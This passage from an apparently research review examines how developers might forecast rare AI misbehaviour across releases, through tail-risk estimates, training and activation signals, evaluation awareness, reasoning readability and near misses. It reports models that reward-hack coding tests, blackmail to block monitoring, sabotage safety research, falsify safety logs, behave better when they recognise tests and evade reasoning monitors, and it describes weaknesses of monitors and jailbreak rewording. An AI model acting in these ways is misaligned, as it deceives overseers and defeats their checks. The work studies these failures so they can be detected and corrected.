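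Importance sampling has to find triggering inputs, though, and sometimes there is no practical way to search for them. When a search finds none, the estimate is zero, which could be dangerously reassuring. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a score that can handle such zeros and a new estimator that also works on internal activity. With roughly equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, the new estimator beat the older extrapolation method on two of three small models and nearly tied on the third. With much larger penalties for underestimates, the older method could do better because it tended to overestimate.

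### Changed usage and adaptive users

Jones and colleagues assume that deployment queries come from the same source as the test queries. They suggest drawing the test queries from past conversations or a small trial release to make this assumption more realistic. But people may use a new release for things they never tried with the old one, especially if the new one can do more.

Even a small change in usage can affect the forecast, because the forecast depends on the rarest queries. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can have almost identical risk scores overall, by two standard measures, and still differ by any amount at the extreme. Comparing old and new traffic on average would therefore not rule out a large difference in the rarest queries. In their password experiment, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest type of attack raised the squared forecast error from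 3.1 to 13.8.

Users who want a harmful answer can also change their wording until they get one. Angell and colleagues had a model rewrite 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make the rewrites more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewrite. Even without rewording, if a query has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, a user who sends it 300 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one.

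Angell and colleagues successfully used some of the rewrites to forecast the highest risk among the rest. But they split the rewrites at random, so different wordings of the same request could appear in both groups, and the second group was only about 2.3 times as large as the first. Their task was much easier than predicting what determined users will try after a release.

### Comparing the curves of two releases

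Nobody appears to have published these curves for successive releases of a model and checked whether changes in them predicted changes in rare failures. Comparing the curves could reveal differences that counts miss. Suppose the model in the worked example is the current release, and its proposed replacement has an elicitation probability of 0.5% for the riskiest 1 in 100 queries and 1% for the riskiest 1 in 1,000. The replacement looks worse at 1 in 100 and no better at 1 in 1,000, but its line rises more slowly, so its forecast at 1 in 100,000 is 3.1%, compared with 13% for the current release.

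In the closest published test, Jones and colleagues used their curves to predict which of two attack-writing models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku, would find the more effective attack for the same cost. The prediction was right in 63% of 223 settings, while always choosing the more common answer would have been right in 54%. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the prediction was right 79% of the time. The curves therefore help somewhat to predict which of two models will produce the more extreme result, but small differences between releases could easily be noise.

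Newer estimators may make it possible to compare releases with fewer trials. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on the inputs where a model tends to fail, and measures error rates of 0.01% to 0.1% with a standard error of about 1% of the rate. Ordinary sampling would need 10 million to 100 million trials for the same precision. The method could distinguish two releases that both score almost perfectly on a benchmark.

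Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, propose comparing candidate models on one fixed distribution of artificial prompts. Each stage of their method might find the response length that only a tenth of prompts exceed, then generate more prompts like the ones that exceeded it. Three such stages reach responses with a probability of 1 in 1,000. The method needs no access to a model's internals, and the researchers applied it to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with as few as 200 evaluations. But they measured only runaway length and, in other models, repetition, and they caution that the probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

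In a proper test across releases, the previous release's fitted line would be a better baseline than its observed failure rate, which would often be zero for failures this rare. Checking the result would still be hard, because a developer would need to search about 100 million responses to find ten instances of a failure that occurs once in ten million.

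## Signals from training and from inside the model

Developers can also look for warnings in the record of a model's training, or in the numbers the network computes as it processes and generates text. Such a signal is most useful if it changes before the model's answers do. If the two change together, the signal is still available before release, but an ordinary test could also have found the misbehaviour, so the signal's only advantage is that it may take less effort to measure.

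### Emergent misalignment

Most of this research is on predicting one defect, emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts misbehaving on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The model praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about subjects unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the effect largely disappeared when Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone was not the cause.

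The size of the effect depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions they had chosen afterwards, but 6% on 48 questions they had registered in advance.

The effect also depends on the model. Schreiber and Goldstein (*Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, 2026) reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on both secure and insecure code, using two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, became significantly more misaligned on insecure code with both seeds. Three others did so with only one seed. A useful signal would therefore have to predict which models will be affected, and do so better than model size, which had a correlation of 0.67 with the severity of the effect.

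### How researchers find and read a direction

At each layer, a network represents each token of text as a list of numbers called activations. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model used in several of these experiments, has 5,120 per token. Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in the space of possible activations, so the activations shift one way when the model acts recklessly and the other way when it acts carefully.

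To find such a direction, researchers ask a model the same questions under two kinds of system instructions, some calling for the trait and some for its opposite. They average the activations in each case, giving *h*⁺ and *h*⁻, and scale the difference to a length of 1:

*d* = (*h*⁺ − *h*⁻) / |*h*⁺ − *h*⁻|

To measure a model's position along *d*, they average its activations on neutral prompts, multiply each number in that average by the matching number in *d*, and add the results.

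In an invented network with only two activations, the activations average (4, 1) under reckless instructions and (1, 5) under careful ones. The difference is (3, −4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives *d* = (0.6, −0.8). If the old release averages (2, 3) on neutral prompts, its reading is −1.2. If the new release averages (3, 2), its reading is 0.2, which is 1.4 further towards recklessness.

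A direction found in this way can also pick up incidental differences between the two sets of text, such as tone. Nadaf reduced this problem by having the model read the same answer twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Researchers can also steer the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations while it writes. If the model then behaves more recklessly, the direction influences that behaviour and isn't merely correlated with it.

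A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that finds directions without anyone choosing a trait first. It learns to rebuild each set of activations by adding together a few directions from a very long list. Each direction in the list is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

### A feature that rose while the tests read zero

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used a sparse autoencoder to look for the cause of emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice about subjects such as health and car maintenance. They measured 2.1 million features on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 whose activation had risen most. They then steered GPT-4o with each of these to find the ten that most strongly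 controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature, called "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned copies suppressed such answers. The rise in this feature's activation separated every misaligned model from every aligned one, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the researchers had ranked the features using nine of the same misaligned models.

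They then varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. With 5% bad examples, or 300, the feature was already substantially more active, but the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

This is the best evidence that an internal signal can reveal something behavioural tests miss, but it doesn't show that the signal appears earlier, because each mixture was a separate training run. A developer whose data stayed at 5% bad examples would have seen the feature rise but never seen misaligned answers on those tests. The feature might be too sensitive, or the tests might not be sensitive enough.

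An experiment on reward hacking supports the second explanation. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on coding tests, for instance by writing the expected answers into the program. The model scored 0% on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that the model trained on cheating had become more deceptive and more willing to remove safety oversight. The feature's higher activity was therefore a sign of a real problem, although a developer would still have needed those other tests to identify it.

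### Before the behaviour or with it

To find out whether the signal or the behaviour comes first, researchers have to measure both repeatedly during one training run. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, using four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They computed activation directions for seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and sycophancy, and saved a checkpoint (a copy of the model) every 10 training steps. For each checkpoint, they measured how far the activations had moved along each direction on 115 neutral prompts. They then fitted a statistical model on four training datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these seven shifts, and tested it on three other datasets.

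A checkpoint counted as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The table compares several monitors on 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous.

| What the monitor measured | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts along seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Shift along one "evil" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the shift in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
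| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The size of the weight change, the natural substitute for code churn, missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. The distance the activations moved was more informative. In the Llama and Gemma models, harmless and harmful training pushed the activations in almost the same direction and differed only in how far. But two Llama runs that had moved equally far in that shared direction gave 4.0% and 29.2% misaligned answers, and telling them apart required the full set of seven shifts.

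The first row shows results from the best of three statistical methods. With the simplest, a linear fit, the seven directions missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. The single "evil" direction ranked the checkpoints just as well with a linear fit. The advantage of using seven directions therefore depends on a more flexible method, which could also make the monitor harder to transfer to another model.

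In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised its first alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly a low-effort way to decide which checkpoints to test properly, since it doesn't require generating and grading answers. All five false alarms were in runs that later became dangerous, so they may have been early warnings.

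### Screening the data before training

A signal taken from the training data would necessarily come before the behaviour. The "evil" direction in the table follows the method of Anthropic's *Persona Vectors* (2025). A persona vector is a difference between average activations, like *d* above. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the method extracts the direction automatically from a written description of the trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that developers can use the vector to monitor a model or to find fine-tuning data that will give the model the trait.

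*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) gives a formula for scoring examples used in preference training, each of which contains a response the model should favour and one it should avoid. The researchers run both responses through the model as it was before this training and subtract one set of average activations from the other. The score is the cosine of the angle between this difference and the direction for the behaviour. It is 1 if training on the example pushes the model exactly in that direction and −1 if it pushes the model in the opposite direction.

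In the invented network, suppose the favoured response averages (3, 1) and the rejected one (1, 2). The difference is (2, −1), and its cosine with the reckless direction (0.6, −0.8) is 0.89. A developer would want to read that example before using it, even if the favoured response looks harmless. The researchers used their scores to trace changes that had already happened. To forecast changes with them, a developer needs a direction for the behaviour beforehand, and won't have one for a kind of misbehaviour nobody has thought of.

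Nadaf tested an even more direct signal, the first update that training would make to the weights. For each of a set of unrelated questions, he took the difference in log-probability between a fixed misaligned answer and a fixed aligned one, and calculated how much the update would shift it towards the misaligned answer. Across questions, the calculated shift correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shift up to 375 steps later.

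This signal is of limited use as an early warning because it mostly predicts which questions are easily affected by any training. It did not pick out the harmful datasets. Ordinary chat data pushed the model towards misaligned answers slightly more than insecure code did. In the finished models, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version, the reverse of the order Betley and colleagues found. Nadaf used one 14-billion-parameter model, in which the effect of insecure code is weak.

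In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that signals from before fine-tuning help predict which questions will draw bad answers. The original model's activations on each question explained 20% to 50% of the variation in how well the fine-tuned model answered. But fitting the prediction equation required the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so a safety team could use this method to choose further questions once testing has begun, but not to decide whether to start training.

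### Reward hacking during training

Reward hacking during reinforcement learning may also be an early sign of worse behaviour. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the pattern in Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, so an honest solution would fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by hard-coding the expected outputs, and its instructions hinted at both. They measured wider misbehaviour with simulated conversations and two scenarios, including one where the model could blackmail someone to stop the company from installing a monitoring system.

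Over 24 training steps, the share of attempts in which the model cheated rose to nearly 100%, and wider misbehaviour rose with it. Wider misbehaviour did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. Because the two rose together, cheating did not give clear advance warning. But cheating is much easier to detect than a willingness to blackmail, and a developer who sees it increasing has good reason to test for other misbehaviour.

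However, the amount of cheating doesn't show how much wider misbehaviour to expect. When Jose and Stastny told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, it learned to cheat but scored about as well on the wider tests as models that had never learned to. Anthropic had found the same, but another replication by Golechha and colleagues found no benefit from such instructions in the models it tested.

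In a third version, Jose and Stastny first trained the model on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as useful and compatible with good behaviour. The model then expressed this view when questioned, even when pressed to abandon it. After learning to cheat, it had higher misalignment scores (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than the models not trained on the documents (0.25 to 0.36), although both groups ended up cheating almost every time. A developer who relied on the model's stated views would have expected it to misbehave less than the others.

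A more precise forecast may be possible when the training method stays the same. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) fine-tuned models to adopt a persona in one subject and measured how often the persona appeared in that subject and in others. The two rates often fell on a straight line after the researchers converted each to a position on a bell curve.

Suppose the line has a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of −1.5. If a model gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions, its position is 0, so the line predicts −1.5 for other subjects, or 6.7% unsafe answers. At 90%, its position is 1.28, so the line predicts −0.47, or 32%. A developer could use this to estimate a hard-to-measure rate from an easier one. But the slope was steeper when the researchers trained only the earlier layers, so a line from the last release may not hold if the developer trains the next one differently.

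### Abrupt transitions

If misalignment appeared suddenly during training, a developer might find a warning sign shortly before it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, misalignment appeared late. They saved a checkpoint about every five steps in runs of about 40 steps and looked for the last one with no significant misalignment. In the seven runs that became misaligned, that checkpoint came between steps 8 and 36, and by then the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average.

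This suggests stopping training early, which would have avoided the misalignment in five of the seven runs while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. The pattern is less useful as a predictor. A model that has nearly mastered its task may be about to become misaligned, but most of the 12 models completed the same training without consistently becoming misaligned. A checkpoint with no significant misalignment may also have a small amount that the test couldn't detect.

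In 2025, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp turn in the path that a minimal add-on to a network's weights took during training, which they linked to the change from aligned to misaligned behaviour. For each training step, they drew one arrow to the add-on's position a few steps earlier and another to its position a few steps later, and took the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is −1 if the path is straight, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it doubles back.

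In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for the same sign in Qwen2.5-14B, which they trained alternately on risky and safe financial advice. They saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't match the change in behaviour or recur when they made the model misaligned again. The measure rose and fell repeatedly whether the model was getting better or worse.

In experiments by Rao and colleagues, 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to cure the model and protect it against further bad training, but this result came from the length of the training answers. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the protection disappeared once the researchers made the lengths similar. They tested only one model, so a sharp turn might still give warning in others, but it needs testing on several models and datasets before anyone relies on it.

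### Comparing two models' internals

Model diffing means comparing the internals of two models. It is the internal method most like comparing two versions of a program, and it might help with new kinds of misbehaviour, which have no previous rate to use as a baseline.

Wang and colleagues' search for the toxic persona feature is one example. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to four open models and also found that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened features for deception, manipulation, sarcasm and jailbreak personas, so the pattern is not limited to GPT-4o. The fine-tuning also weakened features related to safety and to the model's identity as an assistant. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned.

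A feature may seem to change because the researchers used different text, not because the model changed. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to retrain the autoencoder in stages on different combinations of the two models and the two kinds of text.

Another tool, the crosscoder, learns one shared list of features for both models. A feature that only the new model uses may be something training added. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the tool to favour features that differ between the models. In tests on ten models that researchers had deliberately altered, for example by teaching them false facts, the adapted tool reliably found features responsible for the new behaviour. It did better than methods based on sparse autoencoders, but only matched simpler methods that don't use them.

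These ten models had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and each differed from its original by a short, narrow round of training. A new release often has a different architecture from the previous one, so the two models' activations don't correspond number by number. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to such pairs and reserves part of the feature list for each model alone.

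Two releases are easier to compare if they start from the same pretrained model. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that persona directions form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after later training. A developer may therefore be able to compute a direction once and measure it in several releases built on the same base.

Even a good comparison produces only a list of differences that someone has to interpret. When Wang and colleagues repeated the first step of their search without the test prompts that had revealed the misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features that had risen most. A team could read through 100 features before a launch, but it would have to recognise the dangerous ones without knowing what to look for.

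### From spoiled models to ordinary releases

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately misaligned. Wang and colleagues point out that this made their task relatively easy. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that reliably produced it, and the fine-tuning was so brief and narrow that the misaligned features were likely to be among the largest changes. An ordinary release changes many things at once, and a small harmful change could rank far below the largest ones.

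Ordinary data may also have weaker effects. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the standard GPT-4o on flawed material written by people, such as wrong answers to maths problems and vulnerable code from public projects, fewer than 1% of its answers were misaligned as long as the model remained coherent. But Zhang and colleagues found that both the most upvoted and the most downvoted chemistry answers from a question-and-answer site made their models more misaligned, with the downvoted ones having a larger effect. The two groups used different models and grading methods, so it is hard to say how much risk ordinary mistakes in training data create.

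The signals also need recalibrating. Without adjustment, Nghiem and colleagues' monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on that model's own training runs reduced the share it missed to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and it needs examples of the danger in its fitting data. It missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints after the researchers removed every set of harmful advice from that data and then the one remaining dataset that had made all four models misbehave.

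The monitor's false alarm rate would also matter more in ordinary training. In the published test, 46% of checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1 in 100 were dangerous and the error rates stayed the same, about a third of the monitor's alarms would be correct, compared with about 4% of alarms based on the single "evil" direction.

A signal can also stop working if the developer trains the model to keep it low. During fine-tuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) constrained the features linked to emergent misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but the misalignment returned with further training, even though the constraints were still in place. A developer who watched only those features could have missed its return.

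Later training can also change the behaviour in the other direction. Wang and colleagues nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with 35 steps of fine-tuning on correct health advice, using four examples per step. The developer should therefore take any mid-training measurement again once the candidate is complete.

Wang and colleagues suggest building an early-warning system from such features, but they tested theirs on research models, not release candidates. OpenAI has misbehaviour rates from real use for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. If it still has the models, it could measure comparable features in each one and check whether changes in the features predicted the rises and falls in misbehaviour better than assuming the rates would stay the same. The four models give only three transitions, which could be enough to show that the signal fails but are too few to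 prove that it works.

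## Evaluation awareness and readable reasoning as warnings about the tests themselves

Most of the indicators described so far are meant to estimate how often a release will misbehave. Two others mainly help in deciding how far to trust those estimates. The first is evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its scores will overstate how well it behaves otherwise. The second is the readability of a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. Graders often use that text to detect deception, and they will miss more deception if the text becomes harder to follow or leaves things out.

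Neither signal shows that a release has a defect, since a model could recognise every test and still behave the same way in use. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one frontier model's alignment because the model referred to being in a test so often that the results seemed unreliable.

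### How much awareness could hide

Suppose a model recognises the test in a share *a* of runs and never misbehaves in those runs. If the measured misbehaviour rate is *m*, the rate in the other runs is *m*/(1 − *a*). If the measured rate is 3%, the true rate would then be 3.75% if *a* is 20%, and 15% if *a* is 80%. This is the worst case for a model that never behaves worse when it recognises a test, provided that the runs where it recognises the test are otherwise like the rest.

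The difficulty is measuring *a*. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.2's awareness in three ways, with very different results.

| Measure | What the grader does | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection when asked | A separate copy of GPT-5.2 reads the transcript and classifies it as a test or real use | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Spoken awareness | A monitor checks whether the chain of thought states, unprompted, that this is a test of alignment | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
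| Metagaming | A monitor looks for reasoning about oversight or grading | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The true misbehaviour rate could be up to 1.4 times the measured one if *a* is the spoken awareness rate of 26.8%, and up to 91 times if *a* is the detection rate of 98.9%. The right value of *a* probably lies between the two, because a model can notice a test without writing that down, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. GPT-5.2 also seemed to recognise tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests were largely from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

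When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, all three rates were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real use. This is a good reason to trust replays more than traditional tests, although GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, whereas a candidate for release would continue its predecessor's.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) suggest in *EvalDetectBench* that this difference could matter. They had six models judge each other's real coding sessions, and all six were least likely to mistake Claude Opus 4.5's sessions for tests. Which model wrote a session explained about 11% of the variation in the scores. Regenerating up to nine of the last messages with another model did not remove the effect.

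The wording of the question also affects the answer. On two benchmarks built from realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 classified at most 5% of transcripts as tests when asked about their motivation, and over 89% when asked about their origin. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues therefore choose the most revealing questions separately for each model. They still have to assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

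### Changes during training and between models

The best-documented rise in spoken awareness happened while OpenAI was training its reasoning model o3. During reinforcement learning for capabilities, before any safety training, the rate of spoken awareness on alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported this in September 2025, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya investigated it further in OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). The training included no alignment tests, and spoken awareness of alignment testing stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming rose on both kinds of test, including in a scenario where the reasoning got no longer, so longer reasoning alone does not explain why the model mentioned oversight more often.

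The model also increasingly used its own terms, such as "watchers" and "scoreboard", for whatever it treated as its judge. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after a lot of reading by hand. A grader that looked for familiar words like "test" would have undercounted such references.

Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OLMo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from every stage of training. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* compares two successive releases that differ only by about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. The rate at which the model said it was being tested roughly doubled between them. Over the whole of training, that rate started at about 1% in pretraining, rose in fine-tuning, fell sharply in preference training and rose again in reinforcement learning.

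Heidari and colleagues did not find the collapse. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3, they measured spoken awareness at 0.9% after pretraining, 3.4% after fine-tuning, 3.8% after preference training and 6.1% in the final reasoning model. They used different prompts, and nearly all the remarks they counted after pretraining were weak or ambiguous. They instructed their grader to choose the lower score when in doubt, whereas the grader in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts even a hedged remark like "this might be a test". Rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

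Newer models also seem to be better at detecting tests when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured how often a model rates a test transcript as more likely to be a test than a real one (guessing would give 50%). The newest model did best in each of the three closed model families they tested. Scores rose from 76% to 89% for Anthropic, 78% to 83% for OpenAI and 76% to 87% for Google. The Anthropic comparison goes from Haiku, its small model, to Opus, its large one, so size may explain some of that increase.

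### Does awareness change behaviour?

The evidence suggests that models often behave better when they recognise they are being tested. According to the talk summary in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. In May 2026 research from Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, Aranguri and Bloom found that newer open models mention tests more often and that this makes them look safer than they are.

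Awareness can also make a model look more dangerous. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) reports that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it thought the user was testing its boundaries. Inserting either thought into the model's reasoning also shifted compliance, so the thought was at least partly a cause. Two releases could therefore have the same awareness rate but scores that are wrong in opposite directions.

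In other cases, awareness rose and behaviour stayed the same. In one of the o3 scenarios, the model has to fill in a private survey and then give a copy to a safety board, which tests whether it will falsify the copy to hide power-seeking answers. Metagaming increased during training, but the rate of misbehaviour was about the same at the end as at the start. In another scenario, where the model learns that a high score will block its deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% between the end of that training and release. Misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8% over the same period, so metagaming gave no clear advance warning.

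### Measuring whether reasoning is readable

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) divides readability into legibility and coverage. Reasoning is legible if a person can follow it, and has full coverage if it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. For example, a model multiplying 17 by 24 might write "17 × 20 is 340, 17 × 4 is 68, total 408", which is legible and has full coverage. If it writes only "this is easy" before answering 408, its reasoning is legible but has no coverage.

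Another model scores both properties, so a developer can track them from release to release with little effort. Several frontier models scored well in 2025. But the scores measure how a model reasons by default. A model could set out every step towards its answer and leave out the goal that led it there. Emmons and colleagues say developers also need to test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

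A more direct method is to give a monitor the reasoning from cases where the tester already knows whether the model misbehaved, and count how many the monitor judges correctly. Guan and colleagues at OpenAI developed tests of this kind in *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). If the monitor catches fewer of the known cases of misbehaviour in a new release, measured misbehaviour could fall even if the true rate has not.

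This became a practical concern in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating information, and it could sometimes evade monitors when testers told it to. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's statement that the decline was significant at most output lengths.

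This may affect the simulation of internal coding tasks in which Astra produced about half as many serious warnings as Sol. If the monitor relied on Astra's reasoning, some of that fall could be because the reasoning was harder to read. Tests that check what the model did, such as whether it deleted data or made an unauthorised payment, are less affected, and OpenAI reports improvements on those too.

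A developer may be able to predict from a model's design that its reasoning will become less readable. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed by Astra's use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before writing anything. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

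### Two readings of a falling awareness score

If a new release mentions less often than its predecessor that it is being tested, the tests may have become more realistic, which would make their results more trustworthy. The model may also still recognize the tests but no longer mention it, and that would be a reason to trust the results less.

Metagaming sometimes falls even when the tests haven't become more realistic. In one unchanged scenario that tempts the model to falsify safety logs, o3's metagaming fell from 54.9% at the end of its capabilities training to 2.7% at release, and its misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to mention its metagaming.

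Spoken awareness also fell in ChatGPT, from 10.3 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 2.2 for GPT-5.4. A different grader from the one in the table above measured these rates. Williams and colleagues had forecast 2.7, much closer than the previous-rate baseline. The replies came from real conversations, so more realistic tests can't explain the drop. GPT-5.4 may have been less prone to mistake real users for testers.

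A developer can find out whether the tests or the model changed by running both models on both sets of tests. The awareness rates below are invented.

| Model and tests | If only the tests changed | If only the model changed |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, old tests | 20% | 20% |
| Old model, new tests | 5% | 20% |
| New model, old tests | 20% | 5% |
| New model, new tests | 5% | 5% |

A developer who looks only at the first and last rows can't distinguish the two explanations. The system instructions must also stay the same, because *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that removing instructions for a model to reflect on its thinking can eliminate its evaluation awareness.

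If the model changed, the developer still has to find out whether it notices tests less often or only mentions them less often. A drop in the readability of its reasoning over the same period would make the second explanation more likely. Asking the model directly shows whether it can still recognise the tests, but not whether it does so unprompted.

Internal measurements might help, but so far they agree poorly with what models write. Heidari and colleagues found an activation direction that separated test prompts from real ones in each of six open models. A prompt's position along this direction had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the model's stated awareness of being tested. That highest value was for Qwen3-32B. About 95% of its responses stated no such awareness, so even perfect agreement would have given a correlation of only about 0.39. But random directions reached 0.13, so the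 direction they found did little better than a random one.

The most useful check is probably to change whether the model believes it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. If suppressing the internal signs of awareness makes a model misbehave more, even though it never mentioned a test, unspoken awareness was probably improving its score. The developer would need to confirm that the misbehaviour did not come from the intervention damaging the model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a related idea to test whether a model is pursuing reward. Unspoken awareness may already be a problem. According to the forum post *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic's Mythos behaved as if it recognised tests without any sign of this in its chain of thought.

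No published study appears to show that a change in evaluation awareness or in the readability of a model's reasoning predicted a defect that later appeared in use. A fair test of awareness would measure how well it predicts the gap between misbehaviour in tests and in use, rather than the misbehaviour rate itself. It would check whether the tests a model recognises most often are also the ones that most underestimate its misbehaviour in use, and whether awareness predicts the gap better than the previous release's gap does. A test of readability would measure how well it predicts the share of misbehaviour that monitors miss but users or activity logs reveal. Williams and colleagues published awareness rates on traditional tests only for GPT-5.2, so outsiders can't yet run the awareness comparison across their four releases.

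## Near misses and signals from the release process

A developer can also look for warnings outside the model, in near misses and in the release process. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but caused little or none. Near misses happen more often than serious failures, so a developer can count them while serious failures are still too rare to measure.

### From small accidents to large ones

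Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. A factory that recorded 600 harmless accidents could therefore expect about two major injuries, and could prevent them by preventing the harmless accidents.

Fred Manuele, a safety engineer, objected in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011) that Heinrich's ratio can't be checked because nobody can find his original records. He also argued that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones, so a company can greatly reduce minor injuries with almost no change in severe ones.

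Suppose a factory has 1,000 cuts a year, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of turning into a serious injury, and 10 falls from scaffolding, each with a 1-in-10 chance. It should expect 1.1 serious injuries a year, nearly all from falls. If better gloves halve the number of cuts, total accidents drop from 1,010 to 510, but expected serious injuries only drop to 1.05. BP's injury rate gave no warning of the Texas City explosion for much the same reason.

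Near misses can predict serious failures only if the two share causes and the developer reports a steady share of near misses. Suppose two successive releases each attempt 100 unauthorised actions, but monitors catch 20 attempts by the first and 60 by the second. The count triples although the second model is no worse. A factory can't go back and count accidents that nobody reported, but AI developers can store transcripts of what a model did and run today's monitor over last year's transcripts.

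### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

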